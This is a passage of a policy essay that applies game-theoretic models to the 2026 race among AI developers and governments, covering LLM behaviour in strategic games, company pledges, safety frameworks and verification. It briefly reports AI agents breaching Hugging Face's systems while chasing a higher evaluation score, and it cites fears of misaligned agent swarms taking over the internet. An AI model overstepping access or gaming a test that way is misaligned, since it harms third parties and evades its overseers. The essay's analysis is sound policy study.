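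The models' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depended heavily on the story. When given only the payoffs, they chose the self-interested action about 91 percent of the time. Several models cooperated less in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, although players in a stag hunt gain nothing by betraying a cooperative partner. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of stag hunts. People also respond to stories, but changes this large make it hard to say which version of a scenario measures a model's strategy.

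Cobben and colleagues then added arrangements that might help players cooperate. Telling six of the models that a trusted mediator had recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. Some arrangements did harm. In chicken, for example, mutual disasters rose from 6 to 26 percent when players could exchange messages, because a model that expected its rival to give way often refused to give way itself. The mediator's success is weak evidence that a real institution would work, since the instructions told the models that the mediator could be trusted, whereas governments would need reasons to believe it.

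### What model behaviour says about firms and states

A language model in these games has no investors or voters, doesn't suffer if it loses, and has no history with its rival except what the instructions supply. Its choices therefore can't show how much a company values market leadership or how much a government fears defeat, and those values determine which game the company or government is in. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses language models to study theories of international relations, likewise says it doesn't aim to show that the models behave like human decision-makers or states.

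The models also don't err in one consistent direction that researchers could correct for. In the collective-risk game, most gave far more at low risk than a selfish player would. But *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The experiments with people have a related weakness, since they used online participants playing for £2 rather than heads of state. But they at least show how people respond when they can gain or lose something themselves.

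Language models are more useful for preparing experiments. Researchers could use them to run the missing experiment thousands of times and find confusing instructions or unexpected ways to win before paying anyone to play. Models can also help show whether a pattern follows from the rules alone. For example, if a model raced equally often whether or not a disaster was shared, researchers would have reason to check whether it had interpreted the rules correctly before drawing conclusions about deterrence.

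The results matter more directly if companies or governments let AI systems advise them or negotiate for them, because the models' habits would then affect the race. Two governments that relied on copies of Claude Opus 4.5 might find it easy to agree on limits, while a government whose adviser behaved like Grok 4.1 Fast might get advice to accelerate. Anyone planning to use such an adviser would need to test that specific model with its actual instructions and against different kinds of rival, because the experiments showed that all three can affect the adviser's behavior.

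## Which model fits frontier AI in 2026

What companies and governments say and do is the best evidence of which game the competitors are in, and there has been a lot of it in 2026. The choice of model depends on questions of fact: what developers prefer, how large they think the danger and the prize are, whether anyone can tell where the dangerous threshold is, what rivals can see of each other's work, and how many of them would have to hold back.

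### What the companies say they want

At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin*.

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training and that the industry might have to pace development. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would require.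 The letter asks for the option to slow down and doesn't call for an immediate slowdown.

On September 12, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes further proposals made on November 30. Amodei outlined a law under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

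These statements are good evidence that the leading developers prefer joint restraint to joint racing, but players in a prisoner's dilemma have that preference too. The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ in whether a developer would still race if it were sure that its rivals were holding back. Hassabis came closest to saying he would hold back when he answered a question at Davos, but the interviewer had asked whether he would advocate a pause, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely advocate one that bound everybody. Amodei's view that only a law can make every company comply also fits both games, since a law would deter a company that wants to cheat and reassure one that doesn't.

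One signatory's reason for signing fits the assurance game better. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge means that the companies all see the need, all know that the others see it, and all know that the others know this. Such knowledge could help companies that race only because they doubt each other, but not those that would race anyway.

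### Whether their conduct agrees

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws, no real enforcement and increasingly powerful models. In September, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, had argued that AI companies don't need government permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times made a similar point in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), reporting that the same companies were expanding their computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares.

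The fact that companies keep racing is weak evidence that their calls for restraint are insincere, because a company that slows down alone loses ground in an assurance game just as it does in a prisoner's dilemma. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down on its own. But companies would also keep racing in a deadlock, where they would prefer all racing to all slowing down and would be calling for restraint for some other reason.

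Sacks offers such a reason when he alleges "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of complying with Amodei's rules and start-ups can't. The charge fits the risk assessments and audits best, since they would probably weigh more heavily on small companies. It fits the waiting period less well, because that would delay frontier companies' use of their own best models. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes shielding compliant companies from liability. A company looking for protection would more naturally ask for one national standard and immunity from lawsuits.

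The leaders would still gain from a common speed limit because it would help preserve their lead over everyone else, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. A company could propose such a limit out of fear of disaster or out of commercial interest, so we can't infer its motive from the proposal.

Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

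Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to match its rivals' restraint or to exploit it. If 90 percent of companies of the first kind and 60 percent of the second would publish an essay calling for a slowdown, the essay raises the observer's confidence that the company would match restraint from 50 to only 60 percent. If 30 percent of the first kind and 10 percent of the second would accept a long delay, the delay alone raises that confidence to 75 percent. These figures are invented, and the real delay may be weaker evidence because one of its main purposes was to protect Anthropic's model weights from theft, which a company determined to win would also want.

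Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) partly concedes this, saying that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safe practices but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He still considers pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He is therefore proposing a slower race, which a company could sincerely support while refusing to stop.

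### How large the danger and the prize seem

Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of whom put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. Amodei has also put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more, but he wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks very small. If so, the risk depends on who builds the technology. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals then has a reason to stay ahead of them, a motive Tan calls the saviour premium.

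Amodei's most immediate worry is a smaller disaster, in which a swarm of badly aligned AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months of September and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of that damage would fall on people outside the company responsible. A company that cared only about profit would weigh that damage only to the extent that it expected to lose money through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. Liability law therefore affects which game the companies are in, even if everyone agrees on the danger.

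How much winning matters to a developer depends on who the rival is. Amodei has accepted slower progress alongside OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In the models, the worse it is to lose to a rival, the more confidence a developer needs in that rival before it holds back. Anthropic might therefore accept an agreement with American competitors on fairly modest evidence that they would hold back too, and demand much stronger evidence from China.

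### What Washington and Beijing say

President Trump dismissed the September calls for the government to slow AI down, saying the United States was ahead of China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Basu summed up the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

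A government that thinks the danger is small and expects to win may see no dilemma, a situation game theorists call deadlock. Washington's public position fits that description. If Washington holds that view, it would have no use for an agreement, however well inspectors could verify it.

China's position is less clear. At the September summit in Washington, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, and the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House. Beijing did not immediately comment (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

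But a Chinese government spokesperson and a state adviser have rejected the American calls to slow down. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson answered Amodei's essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the adviser, Gao Wen, told a Hong Kong forum on December 2 that "Development is paramount" and argued that rules should make AI trustworthy without holding it back. Gao sits on an advisory committee and doesn't set policy. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence in 2025 with more than $53 billion of investment, as Roussel and colleagues note.

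This resistance may come partly from the terms on offer, since joint restraint on those terms would keep China behind. In his September essay, Amodei also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

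Export controls may slow China down, but they also make China less willing to slow down voluntarily. The model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* can show this effect. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and restraint leaves the two sides level, a side should match its rival's restraint when it puts the chance of losing control above 10 percent. If restraint instead locks that side into an inferior position half as bad as losing the race, the threshold rises to 15 percent. If the inferior position is as bad as losing, the threshold is 20 percent.

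### Whether anyone can locate the dangerous line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that names capabilities at which the company would need stronger safeguards. For the automation of AI research, these thresholds are descriptions of what a model could do:

- OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its "High" level where a model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. Its "Critical" level included the ability to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.
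- Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had a level at which AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.
- Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a level at which AI could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely.

Careful assessors could disagree about whether a model had reached any of these levels, since each depends on how much human work the model would replace. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that capability levels set in advance had proved far more ambiguous than expected. The three companies also set their levels at different points. Each level marks where a company should take more care, which may be well before or well after a disaster becomes possible.

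The July letter is similarly vague. It says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that it's hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months for the swarm is more specific, but it still amounts to 9 months plus or minus a third. That is much less precise than the 10 percent accuracy that warnings needed in Hurlstone's climate games, though the comparison is loose.

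The threshold may also not be fixed. Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can inspect it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, the same capability might be dangerous at one company and safe at another. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, in which the safety threshold moves as research advances, better than it fits a climate tipping point.

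Developers could agree on an artificial line instead. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have them pause when tests detect dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that a company should pause if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is simpler, because an inspector can check a date more easily than a capability. But crossing an artificial line doesn't itself cause a disaster, so an agreement would need penalties to replace the fear of disaster that deters companies from crossing a known natural threshold.

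### What rivals can see

Developers know little about each other's unreleased models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh cite 2026 work by METR as evidence of a gap between companies' deployed and internal capabilities. On November 30, Anthropic revealed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, and rivals presumably learned of it when the public did.

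Caution about releasing models can make this problem worse. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If a company keeps such a model internal but uses it for research, its rivals lose their usual way of learning how much progress it has made. The monitoring lag then grows, even if the company is only trying to protect the public.

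The Hugging Face breach also shows that a developer may not know what its own systems are doing. Fortune reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. An honest company could therefore break an agreement without realising it, and its rivals might find out from a third party.

Amodei's remedy is to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August.

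Evaluators could considerably shorten the lag between American companies if all the companies admitted them and trusted their reports. So far the commitments are voluntary. Amodei disclosed Anthropic's six-week delay in his own essay, and a rival would want confirmation from someone else before matching it. Nothing comparable exists between the United States and China. The new channel is for incidents, so a state could report every accident promptly without disclosing its progress.

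### How many developers must hold back

The number depends on how long the restraint lasts and how far behind the followers are. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus put models with publicly downloadable weights 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Castillo and Chan report that some Chinese models are as capable as advanced American ones by some measures, and are often cheaper to use.

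If the dangerous level is just ahead of the leader, the leader may be able to wait 14 days alone. A wait of 60 to 90 days requires the other leading American companies to take part, and would end at about the time the closest developers of open-weight models reached the leader's present level. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research. For that, China would have to take part, and probably also every developer of open-weight models now within a year or two of the frontier.

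These gaps might change during a slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that restraint by American companies alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Suppose a follower is six months behind and gets half its speed from what it learns from the leaders. If the leaders stopped, catching up would take it a year instead of six months. An agreement among a few American companies could then provide more time than the gap suggests. That time would still run out, and there would be less of it if the follower could make the same advances alone.

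A small group of American companies also answers to one government. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would require government support. The US government could remove the legal obstacles and punish any company that broke an agreement, so the difference between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game matters less for these companies than for states.

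### Different games at the same time

The evidence for American companies fits an assurance game somewhat better than a prisoner's dilemma, though nobody has tested this by giving the companies proof that their rivals had slowed down. The US government's statements fit deadlock. The Chinese government may prefer joint restraint on equal terms, but it has shown no sign of accepting a slowdown that preserves an American lead.

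The two levels affect each other. Companies ask the US government for a rule that would let them all slow down together, and the government declines because it sees itself in a race with China. Qi reports that Chinese experts see both the proposal and the refusal as ways of containing China. This gives Beijing less reason to believe any American offer, which makes the US government's refusal look prudent.

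Payoffs also change with people's beliefs, and Amodei's beliefs have changed quickly. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Anthropic's June policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for regular risk reports and independent evaluation. By September he wanted companies to slow down, and by November he wanted a law. He says his position changed in September because AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer and the Hugging Face breach had shown what misaligned agents might do. He also thinks today's models make extra time for research much more valuable, which adds to the case for restraint.

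The same developments can increase the reward for racing as well as the danger. If AI systems increasingly build their successors, a lead of a few months may grow instead of disappearing. A frightening advance could therefore lead a confident government to speed up even if it makes a cautious company hold back.

Governments may change their minds too. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing. Evidence from the next few months could change which model fits, so the table below lists observations that would count against each one.

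| Model | Conditions under which it fits | Coordination it predicts | Instrument it calls for | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | The prize, multiplied by the extra chance of winning it, exceeds the added expected damage | None that lasts without enforcement | Penalties, liability or a shared prize, which a government can impose on companies | Developers with a real chance to get ahead hold back once rivals do, without any penalty |
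| Assurance game | The added damage is larger than that gain, but each side doubts the other | Joint restraint or joint racing, depending on trust | Verification, costly signals and commitments made in stages | A developer with good evidence that all its rivals are holding back races anyway |
| Threshold public good | Developers know the dangerous line precisely enough that a small shortfall would cost each of them more than it saves | Restraint up to a known line, and too little if its location is very uncertain | Research to locate the line, common tests, and penalties if it stays uncertain | Developers agree on where the line is and cross it anyway, or the danger turns out to depend mainly on each developer's safeguards |
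| Race with a shared disaster | The chance of disaster is high enough that both prefer pacing, and each can respond to a breach before a lead becomes permanent | Pacing or racing at intermediate danger, and a sprint if a decisive final step is near | Evaluators inside companies, fast reporting, and an advance agreement on sharing the benefits | Rivals detect a breach quickly and don't respond, or a brief hidden lead brings lasting dominance |
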